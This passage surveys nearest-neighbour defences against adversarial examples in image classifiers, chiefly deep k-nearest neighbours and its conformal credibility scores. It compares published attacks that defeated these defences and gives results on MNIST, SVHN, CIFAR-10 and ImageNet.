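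Having many features also makes robustness harder to achieve. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* summarises work by Laurent Amsaleg and colleagues, who proved under certain assumptions that attacks on kNN become more effective as the data's intrinsic dimension grows. Intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which the data really vary. Later defences therefore kept the vote among neighbours but found those neighbours by comparing a network's internal activations instead of raw pixels.

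## Deep k-nearest neighbours and the attack that defeated it

In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) searched for neighbours among the activations inside a trained neural network instead of among pixels, with a separate search at every layer. Both had worked on gradient masking, so they knew that a missing gradient does not by itself protect a classifier.

They also expected robustness because disagreement between the early and late layers should expose an attack. If a network labels a picture of a panda a school bus, one of the layers must have moved it away from other pandas and towards buses. A slight change to the pixels should have little effect on the early layers, so the picture's neighbours there should still be pandas. The argument assumes that an image's neighbours in the early layers usually share its class, which is more plausible for digits than for photographs.

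### Counting neighbours at every layer

The defence, deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN), leaves the network's training unchanged. After training, the defender runs every training image through the network and stores each layer's output with the image's label. To classify a new image, DkNN works as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and record the output of each layer.
2. At each layer, find the k training images whose stored outputs are closest, and collect their labels.
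3. For each possible label, count the neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label.
4. Compare this count with the counts for a calibration set, a few hundred labelled images kept out of training.
5. Return the label that compares best, with two scores called confidence and credibility.

The count in step 3 is the label's nonconformity:

α(x, j) = Σ over layers of (number of the k neighbours at that layer whose label is not j)

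Papernot and McDaniel set k to 75 after searching over possible values. Their networks for MNIST and SVHN had four layers, which gives 300 neighbours per image. Their network for GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, had five layers, which gives 375. They measured closeness by the angle between two layer outputs. Early layers can have tens of thousands of activations, so Papernot and McDaniel used locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts similar outputs into the same bucket and searches only that bucket.

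### Conformal prediction

A count of 6 disagreeing neighbours out of 300 means little until one knows how many a normal image has. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and others developed, makes this comparison. The defender computes the nonconformity of the correct label for every calibration image. Papernot and McDaniel used 750 calibration images for MNIST and SVHN, and 850 for GTSRB. The p-value of label j for a new image x is then

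p_j(x) = (number of calibration images with nonconformity at least α(x, j)) / (number of calibration images)

DkNN predicts the label with the largest p-value. That p-value is the prediction's credibility, and confidence is 1 minus the second-largest p-value.

Suppose a clean image of a 4 has 294 neighbours labelled 4 and 6 labelled 9. The label 4 then has a nonconformity of 6. If 210 of the 750 calibration images have a nonconformity of 6 or more, the p-value of the label 4 is 0.28. The label 9 has a nonconformity of 294, and if no calibration image has one that high, its p-value is 0. DkNN returns 4 with confidence 1 and credibility 0.28.

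Suppose an attack changes all the neighbours in the last three layers to 9s but leaves the 75 in the first layer as 4s. The classifier predicts 9, which has a nonconformity of 75. If 15 calibration images have a nonconformity at least that high, the prediction's credibility is only 0.02. The label 4 has a nonconformity of 225, and if 3 calibration images reach that, confidence in the prediction is still 0.996. Confidence measures how poorly the training data support every other label, while credibility measures how well they support the predicted one. Papernot and McDaniel found high confidence on most inputs, so they relied on credibility to detect attacks.

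A label's p-value can't rise as its count of disagreeing neighbours grows, so deep k-nearest neighbours almost always predicts the label with the most neighbours across all layers. The calibration set affects the scores but rarely changes the prediction, so an attacker who only wants a wrong label can ignore it.

Conformal prediction also limits how many clean inputs a defender rejects. If a test image comes from the same source as the 750 calibration images, its correct label's count is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 751 counts, apart from ties. The chance that the correct label gets a p-value below 0.1 is therefore at most 75 in 751. Credibility is never lower than the correct label's p-value, so a defender who rejects every input with credibility below 0.1 rejects, on average, at most about 10 per cent of clean inputs. A threshold of 0.5 may reject up to half of them.

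The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the condition that the test image could swap places with any calibration image without changing the statistics. An attacker breaks this condition by choosing the input, as *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) explains. The threshold limits how many clean images the defender rejects, but not how many adversarial examples get through.

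Researchers later extended conformal prediction to attacked inputs. Robust conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the correct one with a stated probability under any change within the budget. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, also attack the calibration images, and show that a suitable strength for this attack keeps the probability close to its target over a range of test-time attacks. These methods return a set of candidate labels, whereas DkNN has to return one label or reject the input.

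### Tests by Papernot and McDaniel

DkNN barely affected clean accuracy, which changed from 99.2 to 99.1 per cent on MNIST, from 90.6 to 90.9 on SVHN and from 93.4 to 93.6 on GTSRB. Papernot and McDaniel then gave the MNIST and SVHN networks images unlike any in their training data, and compared DkNN's credibility with each network's softmax score, its highest class probability.

| Network and images | Average softmax score | Average credibility |
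|---|---|---|
| MNIST network, letters from notMNIST | 33% | 6% |
| MNIST network, digits rotated by 45° | 31% | 9% |
| SVHN network, CIFAR-10 photographs | 52% | 15% |
| SVHN network, house numbers rotated by 45° | 33% | 18% |

Credibility is lower in every row, as it should be, but the two scores have different scales. Softmax scores on clean images are usually close to 1, while Sitawarin and Wagner measured an average credibility of only 0.66 on clean MNIST digits. The overlap between the scores for clean and unfamiliar images is therefore more informative than a low average.

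Papernot and McDaniel also searched the test sets for images that DkNN assigned with high credibility to a class that differed from their label. The images they show are ambiguous or mislabelled, such as an MNIST 4 labelled as a 9.

They generated adversarial examples by running three standard attacks against the plain network: FGSM; the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start; and the ℓ2 Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no fixed budget. They then gave the resulting images to DkNN.

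| Dataset | Attack | Plain network | DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM, 0.25 | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | BIM, 0.25 | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | FGSM, 0.05 | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | BIM, 0.05 | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | FGSM, 0.1 | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| GTSRB | BIM, 0.1 | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| GTSRB | Carlini-Wagner | 3.0% | 74.5% |

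DkNN did better than the plain network in every test. The largest gains were against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which Papernot and McDaniel ran with settings that let it stop as soon as the network made a mistake. The resulting images lie just across the network's decision boundary, where most neighbours may still have the right label. BIM runs for all its steps, and DkNN mislabelled more than 80 per cent of the images it produced on all three datasets.

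These are effectively transfer attacks, since none of them took the neighbours into account. BIM reduced accuracy this far without targeting DkNN, so an attack designed for DkNN was likely to reduce it further.

Papernot and McDaniel acknowledged that the error rate remained high, but argued that credibility could identify most of the mistakes. On GTSRB, most adversarial examples had a credibility below 0.5, while the plain network's wrong answers on FGSM and BIM examples often had a softmax score above 0.9. They also found that, in the early layers, adversarial examples had neighbours with a wider mix of labels than clean images did. But a credibility threshold of 0.5 can reject up to half of all clean inputs, and they did not report how many attacks a lower threshold would catch.

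### Copying another image's first layer

Papernot and McDaniel did try an adaptive attack, and assumed an attacker who knew the training set. They adapted a method from Sara Sabour and colleagues, which alters an image until one of the network's layers responds to it as it would to a different image, called the guide. The guide came from another class and was the image whose first-layer output was closest to that of the image under attack. The attacker then solves

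minimise ‖f₁(guide) − f₁(x + δ)‖ subject to ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε

where f₁ is the output of the first layer. Each layer computes its output from the one before, so a perfect match at the first layer would give a perfect match at all the others, along with the guide's neighbours.

The attack succeeded on 19.6 per cent of MNIST images at a budget of 0.3, and on 70.0 per cent of SVHN images at 0.1. Papernot and McDaniel considered DkNN robust to the attack because the successful images looked ambiguous or resembled the wrong digit. They concluded that norm budgets are a poor measure of what people notice.

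The images they printed support this, but they did not ask people to label a larger sample, and a 70 per cent success rate for the attack is high against any defence. The attack is also harder than it needs to be. It concentrates on the first layer, where the network has amplified a small change the least, and it tries to copy the entire response to a single image. To change DkNN's answer, an attacker only needs a wrong class to get more of the 300 votes than the correct one, and those votes can come from any training images at any layers.

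### A soft vote at every layer

Sitawarin and Wagner built their 2019 attack around those votes. They replaced the hard rule, by which a stored example votes only if it lies within η, the distance to the k-th neighbour, with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αu)), where u = distance − η

The result is close to 0 for an example well inside the threshold and close to 1 for one far outside it. Reducing this value brings the example closer to getting a vote. A larger α makes the curve steeper and more like the original rule. Sitawarin and Wagner used α = 4.

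For DkNN, they add up these terms over all the layers:

minimise over δ: Σᵢ Σ_λ wᵢ · σ( ‖f_λ(xᵢ) − f_λ(x + δ)‖₂ − η_λ )

Here f_λ is the output of layer λ, and xᵢ is one of the training images the attacker selected. The weight wᵢ is +1 if that image belongs to the wrong class the attacker is aiming for, and −1 otherwise. The change δ must stay within the budget and leave a valid image.

One run of the attack goes as follows:

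1. Choose a wrong class close to the input, and select the 75 training images from it whose first-layer outputs are closest to the input's.
2. Set η_λ at each layer to the average distance between a training image and its 75th neighbour.
3. Take 400 gradient steps to reduce the sum.
4. Near the end of the run, at steps 320, 360 and 400, check whether the real DkNN now gives a wrong label.

All the selected images come from the wrong class, so every weight is +1 in practice. The layer outputs are rescaled to length 1, so every distance is between 0 and 2. With α = 4, the sigmoid's slope is 1 for a training image at the threshold and only 0.07 for one that is 1 unit further away. Gradient descent therefore mostly reduces the distances to images that are close to getting a vote, and images much further away have little effect on it. Without the sigmoid, the attack would keep reducing distances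 that had no effect on the outcome.

Because the votes are summed over layers, the attacker can also target the layers where neighbours are easiest to change. In one example from Sitawarin and Wagner, the attack makes the classifier label a 6 as a 5. The closest neighbours in the first layer are still mostly 6s, but nearly all of those in the last layer are 5s. Papernot and McDaniel predicted this disagreement between layers, but the later layers still outvote the first.

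### Results on MNIST

Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt DkNN with the same network design and k = 75, and compared three attacks on it. The mean attack, the simplest, moves an image in a straight line towards the average image of another class. The "older attack" in the table is Papernot and McDaniel's. The table's sizes and credibilities are averages over successful adversarial examples, except in the row for clean images.

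| Attack | Accuracy | Mean ℓ2 size | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.83% | – | 0.664 |
| Mean attack | 13.13% | 4.408 | 0.017 |
| Older attack, ℓ2 | 16.02% | 3.459 | 0.019 |
| New attack, ℓ2 | 0.00% | 2.164 | 0.048 |
| Older attack, ℓ∞ 0.2 | 88.91% | 2.660 | 0.081 |
| New attack, ℓ∞ 0.2 | 17.44% | 3.476 | 0.104 |
| Older attack, ℓ2 about 3.5 | 50.04% | 3.435 | 0.139 |
| New attack, ℓ2 about 3.5 | 0.59% | 3.375 | 0.376 |

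At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, DkNN has 88.91 per cent accuracy under the older attack and 17.44 per cent under the new one. The images and the defence are the same, so more than 70 points of apparent robustness came from the older attack's weakness. When Sitawarin and Wagner raised the budget to 0.3, accuracy fell to zero. At that budget, Papernot and McDaniel's attack had fooled their own version of DkNN on only 19.6 per cent of images.

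The first pair of ℓ2 attacks had no fixed limit on the length of the change. They penalised length instead, so it could vary between images. The new attack fooled DkNN on every image, with changes averaging 2.164 in length. That is slightly less than the 2.236 from switching five pixels from black to white, though the attack spreads the change over more pixels. In the last two rows, where both attacks were held to roughly the same length, the older attack failed on half the images and the new one on fewer than 1 in 100.

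Sitawarin and Wagner made little effort to tune their attack. They chose the 75 training images only once, at the start, and never updated the thresholds as the attack changed the image, so the true robust accuracy could be lower still. They tested only on MNIST, reasoning that other datasets are usually easier to attack. That seems reasonable for SVHN, where even the older attack succeeded on 70 per cent of images at half the budget.

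They also attacked an ordinary kNN classifier on pixels, again with k = 75. Its clean accuracy was lower than DkNN's, at 95.74 per cent, but its accuracy was still 85.14 per cent under attack at the ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. Part of this difference is probably due to a weak attack on plain kNN, since exact attacks on such classifiers find much smaller changes than heuristic attacks do.

However, learned layers probably make the vote easier to change. A network layer can magnify a small change to the image many times, as a learned distance can, and the safe radius shrinks accordingly. Ordinary training does not limit this magnification.

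In *AdvKnn*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) defeated DkNN in a different way. They trained a small extra layer to predict what share of an image's neighbours belongs to each class. This layer has a gradient, so they could run BIM through it. With the budgets from the 2018 tests, DkNN's accuracy under BIM fell from 16.80 to 5.97 per cent on MNIST and from 17.90 to 10.23 per cent on SVHN. Two attacks that smooth the vote in different ways therefore both show that DkNN's predictions are not robust.

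### Rejecting inputs with low credibility

The defender can still refuse to classify inputs with low credibility. Most adversarial examples from the new attack had a credibility below 0.1, while about 55 per cent of clean test images scored between 0.9 and 1. Sitawarin and Wagner therefore tried rejecting every input that scored below 0.1.

This rejection rule lowered clean accuracy from 98.83 to 91.15 per cent, because it rejected many images that DkNN had classified correctly. It also accepted 28 per cent of the adversarial examples at a budget of 0.2, and 43 per cent at 0.3. DkNN mislabels about 83 per cent of images at 0.2, so the attacker causes undetected errors on roughly 23 per cent of all images. At 0.3 DkNN mislabels every image, so the undetected error rate is 43 per cent.

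The filter is useful, because without it the attacker would succeed on 83 and 100 per cent of images. But 91 per cent is a poor clean accuracy for MNIST, and most of the loss comes from how conformal prediction works. A threshold of 0.1 can reject up to about 10 per cent of clean images, and here it lowered accuracy by nearly 8 points. Li and colleagues found the same pattern at a threshold of 0.5, which rejected 47.54 per cent of clean images and 71.42 per cent of the adversarial examples in one of their tests. A better network would reduce this loss only if most of its clean images had exactly the same low count of disagreeing neighbours, because tied images all get the same high p-value.

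In a 2019 blog post, *How to know when machine learning does not know*, Papernot and Frosst disputed that the attack defeats DkNN. They argued that an attacker has to achieve high credibility as well as a wrong label, so DkNN's robustness cannot be judged from accuracy alone. They also suggested that the attack succeeded partly because it was untargeted. Aiming for the closest wrong class makes the search easier, but it tends to produce ambiguous images, which should receive low credibility.

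They were right that rejection is part of the defence. However, Sitawarin and Wagner had tested rejection, and their attack got past it fairly often, although it was not designed to. Its objective rewards any change that gains votes, but only until the label is wrong. Its adversarial examples had a mean credibility of 0.376, well above the rejection threshold of 0.1, with perturbations of ℓ2 length about 3.5. Li and colleagues reached a mean credibility of 0.46 at a length of 3.0.

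The best evidence for the defence on this point comes from Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), who were attacking it. In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, they found that even a stronger attack needed perturbations with average ℓ2 norms of 3.39 to 4.03 to get high credibility, and that people could clearly see these changes. An ℓ2 attacker on MNIST therefore seems to need large perturbations to get high credibility, although Sitawarin and Wagner warned that a better attack might need smaller ones.

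Papernot and Frosst also presented credibility as a better way to recognise inputs that the training data do not support, and said they were not claiming that the underlying network had become robust. This was more modest than the 2018 claim by Papernot and McDaniel, who described DkNN as robust to the adaptive attacks they had considered.

### Credibility as a detector

Sitawarin and Wagner agree that credibility is a more robust signal of an attack than a softmax score. An attacker can often make a network as confident as they like in a wrong answer, but a high credibility score also requires enough neighbours from the predicted class. This does not show how credibility compares with other detectors.

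Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, built a detector by training a simple classifier on DkNN's p-values to separate clean images from attacked ones. They tested it with six standard attacks that were not designed to evade it. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random clean image, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Their own detector compares an image's neighbours with the training images that most influenced the network's decision. These are some of the results for DkNN and for their detector.

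| Dataset | Attack | DkNN | Cohen and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 96.88% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 86.83% | 98.31% |
| CIFAR-100 | Carlini-Wagner | 93.77% | 96.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 73.78% | 96.60% |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | 95.15% | 99.59% |
| SVHN | PGD | 79.07% | 96.18% |

DkNN detects the Carlini-Wagner attack well and PGD less well, and its accuracy in 2018 followed the same pattern. It usually performed worse than the other detectors in the comparison.

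DkNN performed very poorly when Cohen and colleagues used all the layers, so the results above use only the last layer before the class scores. The poor performance is a problem for DkNN because the case for it depended on comparing early layers with late ones. Cohen and colleagues' 34-layer network was much deeper than Papernot and McDaniel's, and its early layers may contain little information about what a photograph shows. DkNN's four layers on MNIST are an easier setting for this comparison.

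Detectors should also be tested against attackers who know about them. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020) includes such an attack. The attack gives each training image a vote that fades smoothly with distance, adds up the votes over layers, and looks for a small change to the input that lowers the ratio of votes for the right class to votes for a chosen wrong one. Against this attack and several standard ones, DkNN worked well in some cases and failed in others.

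### Training for better credibility

The original DkNN used networks that nobody had trained with neighbours in mind. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, tried to make the layers more suitable. For an image i in a batch, their loss is

−log [ Σ over images j of the same class of e^(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) / Σ over all other images k of e^(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/T) ]

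where x is either the image itself or its representation in a hidden layer, and T controls how quickly an image's influence fades with distance. The loss is low when images sit close to others of their own class, and high when the classes are mixed together.

Frosst and colleagues trained the network to mix the classes in its hidden layers, although a nearest-neighbour defence might seem to need well-separated classes. They used the usual cross-entropy loss to separate the classes at the output. They suggest that a hidden layer trained this way groups images by features that several classes share. An unfamiliar image has none of the usual features, so it lies away from all the groups and has fewer neighbours than normal from the predicted class.

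Average clean accuracy rose slightly, from 98.82 to 99.16 per cent on MNIST. Under FGSM and BIM, credibility followed accuracy more closely than in an ordinary network, so low credibility was a better sign of a mistake. The improvement also appeared with examples transferred from other networks, which makes the most common kinds of gradient masking an unlikely explanation. But Frosst and colleagues explicitly did not claim robustness, and the attacks targeted the network, not the neighbour search, so their result doesn't show whether the defence would withstand Sitawarin and Wagner's attack.

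### Digits that change their meaning

Some of the successful attacks made the image look like a different digit. In Sitawarin and Wagner's examples, a few of the 4s have closed tops and could pass for 9s, and one 3 looks close to an 8. Such cases count as errors in the accuracy figure even when a person would agree with the classifier, as with the altered digits in Ross and Doshi-Velez's study.

This weakens the ℓ2 results more than the ℓ∞ ones. Sitawarin and Wagner report that ℓ2 changes often altered the digit itself, such as by fading the line that distinguishes a 6 from a 5. The ℓ∞ changes usually spread over the whole image without affecting how a person would read it, so the fall to 17.44 per cent at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 is hard to attribute to ambiguous digits. Nobody had people label either set of images, so the share of attacks that really changed the digit is unknown.

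### Neighbours as explanations

DkNN can also explain a prediction by showing the training images it is based on. Papernot and McDaniel tried this on a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a standard ImageNet network labels "basketball". Pierre Stock and Moustapha Cissé had used the photograph as evidence of racial bias in the network.

Seven of the ten nearest training images in the predicted class showed black basketball players, and three showed white ones. The ball was often in the air near the top of the picture. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket". The ten nearest images in that class all showed white tennis players, often in white clothes on a green background, as in the photograph. They concluded that the ball had probably contributed to the original label, along with skin colour.

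One photograph illustrates such explanations but does not test how well they work. Still, this use of DkNN does not require robustness, since an engineer looking for faults in a model or its training data usually faces no attacker. If there is an attacker, the explanation becomes unreliable, because an attack that changes the neighbours also changes the evidence DkNN shows.

Sitawarin and Wagner still saw promise in the approach after attacking it. Their workshop slides, *On the Robustness of Deep k-Nearest Neighbor* (2019), describe kNN and DkNN as apparently more robust than other algorithms without special training, because the attacks need larger changes to the input. The slides propose weighted voting and mention work already under way to run DkNN on the layers of an adversarially trained network.

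## Nearest-neighbour search over learned features

After DkNN, researchers tried to make the neighbour vote harder to change by storing far more images or by comparing images using features that change less under attack. Attacks on these defences also improved.

### Searching billions of images

Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, built the largest databases. They assumed that an attack pushes an image off the sheet of natural images, and that replacing it with its nearest natural neighbours would bring it back. Their defence works as follows:

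1. Run the image through a ResNet-50 and compress the output of a late layer to 256 numbers.
2. Find the 50 stored images whose numbers are closest.
3. Look up the class probabilities that the same network gave each of those images beforehand.
4. Average these probabilities, giving more weight to the neighbours the network was sure about, and return the class with the highest average.

Each neighbour's weight is the sum of the cubed gaps between its top class probability and each of the next 20 highest. If the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other ImageNet classes, a neighbour with a top probability of 0.9 counts about 750 times as much as one with 0.1.

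DkNN needs labelled neighbours, but this defence uses the network's own predictions for the neighbours, so the stored images don't need labels. The largest database held 50 billion random images from a social media site. Another held a billion images with hashtags that matched ImageNet classes.

The main attack was PGD with 10 steps and an ℓ2 budget of 6 per cent of the image's ℓ2 norm. For an image with values of about 0.5, this allows a typical change of about 8/255 per value. In the "grey-box" test, the attacker used the defender's ResNet-50 but knew nothing about the neighbour search. In the "black-box" test, the attacker used a smaller network, ResNet-18.

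| Defence | Clean | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| 1.3 million images (ImageNet) | 47.1% | 28.6% | 31.2% |
| 100 million images (Flickr) | 61.3% | 30.9% | 39.5% |
| 1 billion images, matching hashtags | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% |
| 50 billion images, random | 67.6% | 42.7% | 49.1% |
| Averaging over random crops | 65.2% | 45.6% | 51.2% |

Each doubling of the database added a roughly constant number of percentage points. At the same database size, choosing relevant images added 1 to 4 points. The database of 50 billion images did worse than the one with a billion chosen images, although its features were also more heavily compressed. The last row shows an earlier defence that averages the network's predictions over random crops of the image. It needs no database, and under the grey-box attack it did almost as well as a database of a billion images.

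These attackers did not know about the defence, so Dubey and colleagues also designed two attacks for attackers who did. One changes the image to move its features away from those of its 50 nearest neighbours. When the attacker had the defender's billion images, the defence gave only limited robustness, and Dubey and colleagues say it breaks in this setting. When the attacker had a different database of 500 million images, the defence remained effective as long as the two databases shared few images.

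They argue that a real attacker would struggle to obtain the same hundreds of millions of images. This makes the defence depend on keeping the database secret, contrary to Kerckhoffs's principle. Secrecy may not be enough, because an attacker who has the feature network could move an image's features towards those of any picture of another class. In most large databases, the new neighbours would tend to come from that class. Neither of the two attacks used this method.

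### One layer instead of four

A few months after their attack on DkNN, Sitawarin and Wagner proposed a simpler defence in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*. It searches for 75 neighbours in only the last convolutional layer. They reasoned that a robust network's output has to change slowly with its input, so the network struggles to separate nearby images of different classes, whereas a vote among neighbours can switch abruptly between them.

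They compared features from several kinds of training on MNIST, using a slightly modified version of their 2019 attack. The last column shows the average ℓ2 length of the change the attack needed.

| Features | Clean accuracy | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 94.57% | 3.14 |
| Ordinary network | 98.70% | 2.11 |
| Network trained to separate the classes | 99.40% | 1.71 |
| Autoencoder | 95.09% | 3.07 |
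| Adversarially trained network | 97.26% | 3.04 |
| The same network without the vote | 94.70% | 2.91 |

An autoencoder learns to compress an image and rebuild it, without using labels. In the headline MNIST result, fooling a nearest-neighbour classifier that used the autoencoder's features took a change of 3.07, compared with 2.3 for the best earlier defence. On CIFAR-10, fooling the best model took a change of 2.30. Sitawarin and Wagner report a 1.7-point drop in clean accuracy on MNIST relative to the earlier defence, but this figure matches the result for the adversarially trained network, while the drop for the autoencoder was 3.9 points.

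The features that separated the classes best gave the highest clean accuracy and the least robustness. Sitawarin and Wagner suggest that pulling each class into a tight cluster makes a network especially sensitive to changes in its input.

There were already signs that the attack was missing adversarial examples. It did poorly against a network adversarially trained for ℓ∞ attacks, but an attack that used only the predicted labels fooled that network with an average change of about 2.0 on the first 100 images. Sitawarin and Wagner suspected gradient masking. The label-only attack did no better than theirs against the autoencoder and the network trained for ℓ2 attacks, but they still thought smaller changes were likely to exist.

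They also built a version with a certificate, which uses one neighbour and a network that never increases the distance between two inputs. A change to the image then moves its features by no more than the size of the change, so the half-gap certificate for one neighbour applies to the image too. The average certified distance on MNIST was 0.86. The certificate covered 80 per cent of test images for changes of up to 0.5, and 36 per cent for changes of up to 1.

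### The 2020 attack

Sitawarin and Wagner then rebuilt their attack. For a classifier that searches among pixels, the new version solves

minimise over δ: Σᵢ max{ wᵢ · ( ‖xᵢ − (x + δ)‖₂² − η² ) + Δ, 0 } + c · ‖δ‖₂²

The attack's guides are training images xᵢ. As before, the weight wᵢ is +1 if xᵢ comes from a wrong class and −1 if it comes from the correct class. η is now the distance from the altered image to its k-th neighbour, Δ is a tiny margin that prevents ties, and c sets how strongly the attack penalises large changes. The attack again measures distances between layer outputs when the defence uses a network.

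The hinge function max{·, 0} replaces the sigmoid of the 2019 attack. If η is 2, a wrong-class guide at distance 3 contributes 9 − 4 = 5 to the sum, so the search moves the image towards it. Once the image is within 2 of that guide, the contribution is zero. A correct-class guide at distance 1.5 contributes 4 − 2.25 = 1.75, which falls to zero as the image moves away to a distance of 2. When every guide is on the desired side, only the last term remains, and the search starts to shrink the change.

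Sitawarin and Wagner replaced the sigmoid because Euclidean distances have no upper limit and the sigmoid's exponential can produce numbers too large or too small for the computer to store.

The full search goes as follows:

1. Start from the original image with a little random noise.
2. Choose the guides. Half are the closest training images of the correct class, and half are the closest ones from a single wrong class.
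3. Take gradient steps. Every 20 steps, compute η again and choose new guides for the image as it now is.
4. Repeat with different values of c, and keep the smallest change that fools the real classifier.
5. Run the whole search again from each of the three nearest training images of other classes.

The updates in step 3 matter because the image's neighbours change as it moves, and an attack with fixed guides may pull it towards images that are no longer relevant. The extra starting points keep the search from getting stuck near the original image without finding a mistake. The classifier usually gives a training image of another class a different label from the original's, so an attack that starts there only has to bring the image closer to the original.

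To check the new attack, Sitawarin and Wagner ran it on a plain kNN classifier that told 3s from 5s, with 2,000 stored MNIST images. For one neighbour, the exact attack by Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues finds the true minimum adversarial distance, which averaged 2.48, but it took 30 hours for the whole test. The 2019 attack took about one minute and averaged 3.43, which is 39 per cent too high. The new attack took about five minutes and averaged 2.75, which is 11 per cent too high. For five neighbours, the new attack found a shorter distance (3.09) than Yang and colleagues' approximate attack (3.25), which took 44 hours.

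### Results for all the defences

These are the results on the full MNIST dataset. Each distance is an average over 100 images that the classifier originally got right. For the two networks without a vote, Sitawarin and Wagner used the Carlini-Wagner attack.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | 2019 attack | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.78% | – | 1.40 |
| Adversarially trained network | 96.47% | – | 2.83 |
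| kNN on pixels | 96.71% | 3.32 | 2.19 |
| DkNN | 98.77% | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| DkNN, adversarially trained | 97.73% | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| Single layer | 99.10% | 2.10 | 1.52 |
| Single layer, adversarially trained | 98.71% | 2.93 | 2.30 |
| Dubey and colleagues | 98.38% | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| Dubey and colleagues, adversarially trained | 96.80% | 2.70 | 2.40 |

Under the 2019 attack, kNN on pixels and the adversarially trained single-layer defence both appeared more robust than the adversarially trained network. No defence appeared more robust than that network under the new attack. Sitawarin and Wagner concluded that adversarial training was still a strong baseline that beat every defence they tested.

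Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt the defence by Dubey and colleagues for MNIST, using only the MNIST training images as its database. With ordinary features, it did slightly worse than an ordinary network with no defence. Sitawarin and Wagner did not test it on ImageNet and say they can't conclude that it would fail there. The MNIST result removes one reason to expect robustness from the method, but it doesn't test the effect of a database of a billion images.

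Sitawarin and Wagner have since marked the code for their single-layer defence as deprecated and its reported results as inaccurate, because the newer attack finds smaller changes. They now say the defence does not significantly improve on adversarial training, except possibly in clean accuracy. The table supports that exception, since the vote over adversarially trained features had 98.71 per cent clean accuracy, about two points more than the adversarially trained network.

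The 2020 tests did not include the autoencoder or CIFAR-10, so they give no corrected values for the 3.07 and 2.30. The autoencoder had behaved much like kNN on raw pixels, for which the new attack cut the distance by a third. The certified distances do not depend on any attack, so the correction does not affect them.

### Features and votes

A nearest-neighbour vote over learned features may withstand an attack because of the features or because of the vote. Comparing the vote with the final layer of the same network can separate the two effects.

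A nearest-neighbour vote over ordinary features adds little protection against ℓ∞ attacks. Li and colleagues tested such a vote over the last convolutional layer of an ordinary network. BIM attacks on the network's own output reduced the vote's accuracy to 2.14 per cent on MNIST and 15.26 per cent on SVHN. Their AdvKNN attack, which uses a model trained to imitate the vote, reduced it further to 1.03 and 9.28 per cent, but was slightly less effective than BIM on Fashion-MNIST. When the features are this fragile, an attacker hardly needs an attack designed for the vote.

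Adversarially trained features make a larger difference. Wang, Chen and Hero (2021), in *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors*, adversarially trained VGG16, a 16-layer network, at a budget of 4/255. Their method, DAEkNN, holds one vote among the clean training images and another among attacked copies of them. It then combines the votes, with more weight on whichever set of neighbours is closer. It does this in the third and fourth of the network's five blocks of layers. These are the CIFAR-10 results under PGD with 10 steps at 8/255:

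| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.24% | 0.06% |
| Vote over its features | 91.78% | 0.06% |
| Adversarially trained network | 85.56% | 31.62% |
| Vote over its features | 79.90% | 46.66% |
| Votes with attacked copies (DAEkNN) | 78.44% | 50.48% |

Most of the gain comes from the features, since changing them raises the vote's accuracy from almost zero to 46.66 per cent. The vote seems to add 15 points to the adversarially trained network's own accuracy, and the attacked copies add nearly 4 more. However, the evaluation did not include an attack designed for DAEkNN. The PGD attack followed the loss at the network's output without accounting for the neighbours, so it disturbed the earlier layers used in the vote only as a side effect.

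### The ASK attack

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ASK*, a paper from much the same group, provided a more suitable attack. For each class, it finds the K training images closest to the input and computes their average similarity to the altered image. It treats these averages as class scores s and computes the usual cross-entropy:

loss = −log( e^(s of the correct class) / Σ over all classes of e^s )

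The attack then increases this loss with PGD. The scores vary smoothly with the image, and every wrong class contributes to the loss, so the attacker does not have to choose a target class in advance. If the defence uses several layers, the attack maximises a weighted sum of their losses.

The tests again used a VGG16 adversarially trained at 4/255 and a test budget of 8/255. A vote over the third and fourth blocks, using cosine similarity, had 54.9 per cent accuracy under the 2019 attack, 54.1 under AdvKNN and 41.0 under the ASK attack. On Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, a vote over the fourth block alone had 56.5 per cent accuracy under the 2019 attack and 26.7 under ASK. Wang and colleagues did not compare ASK with the 2020 attack, which would have been the harder test.

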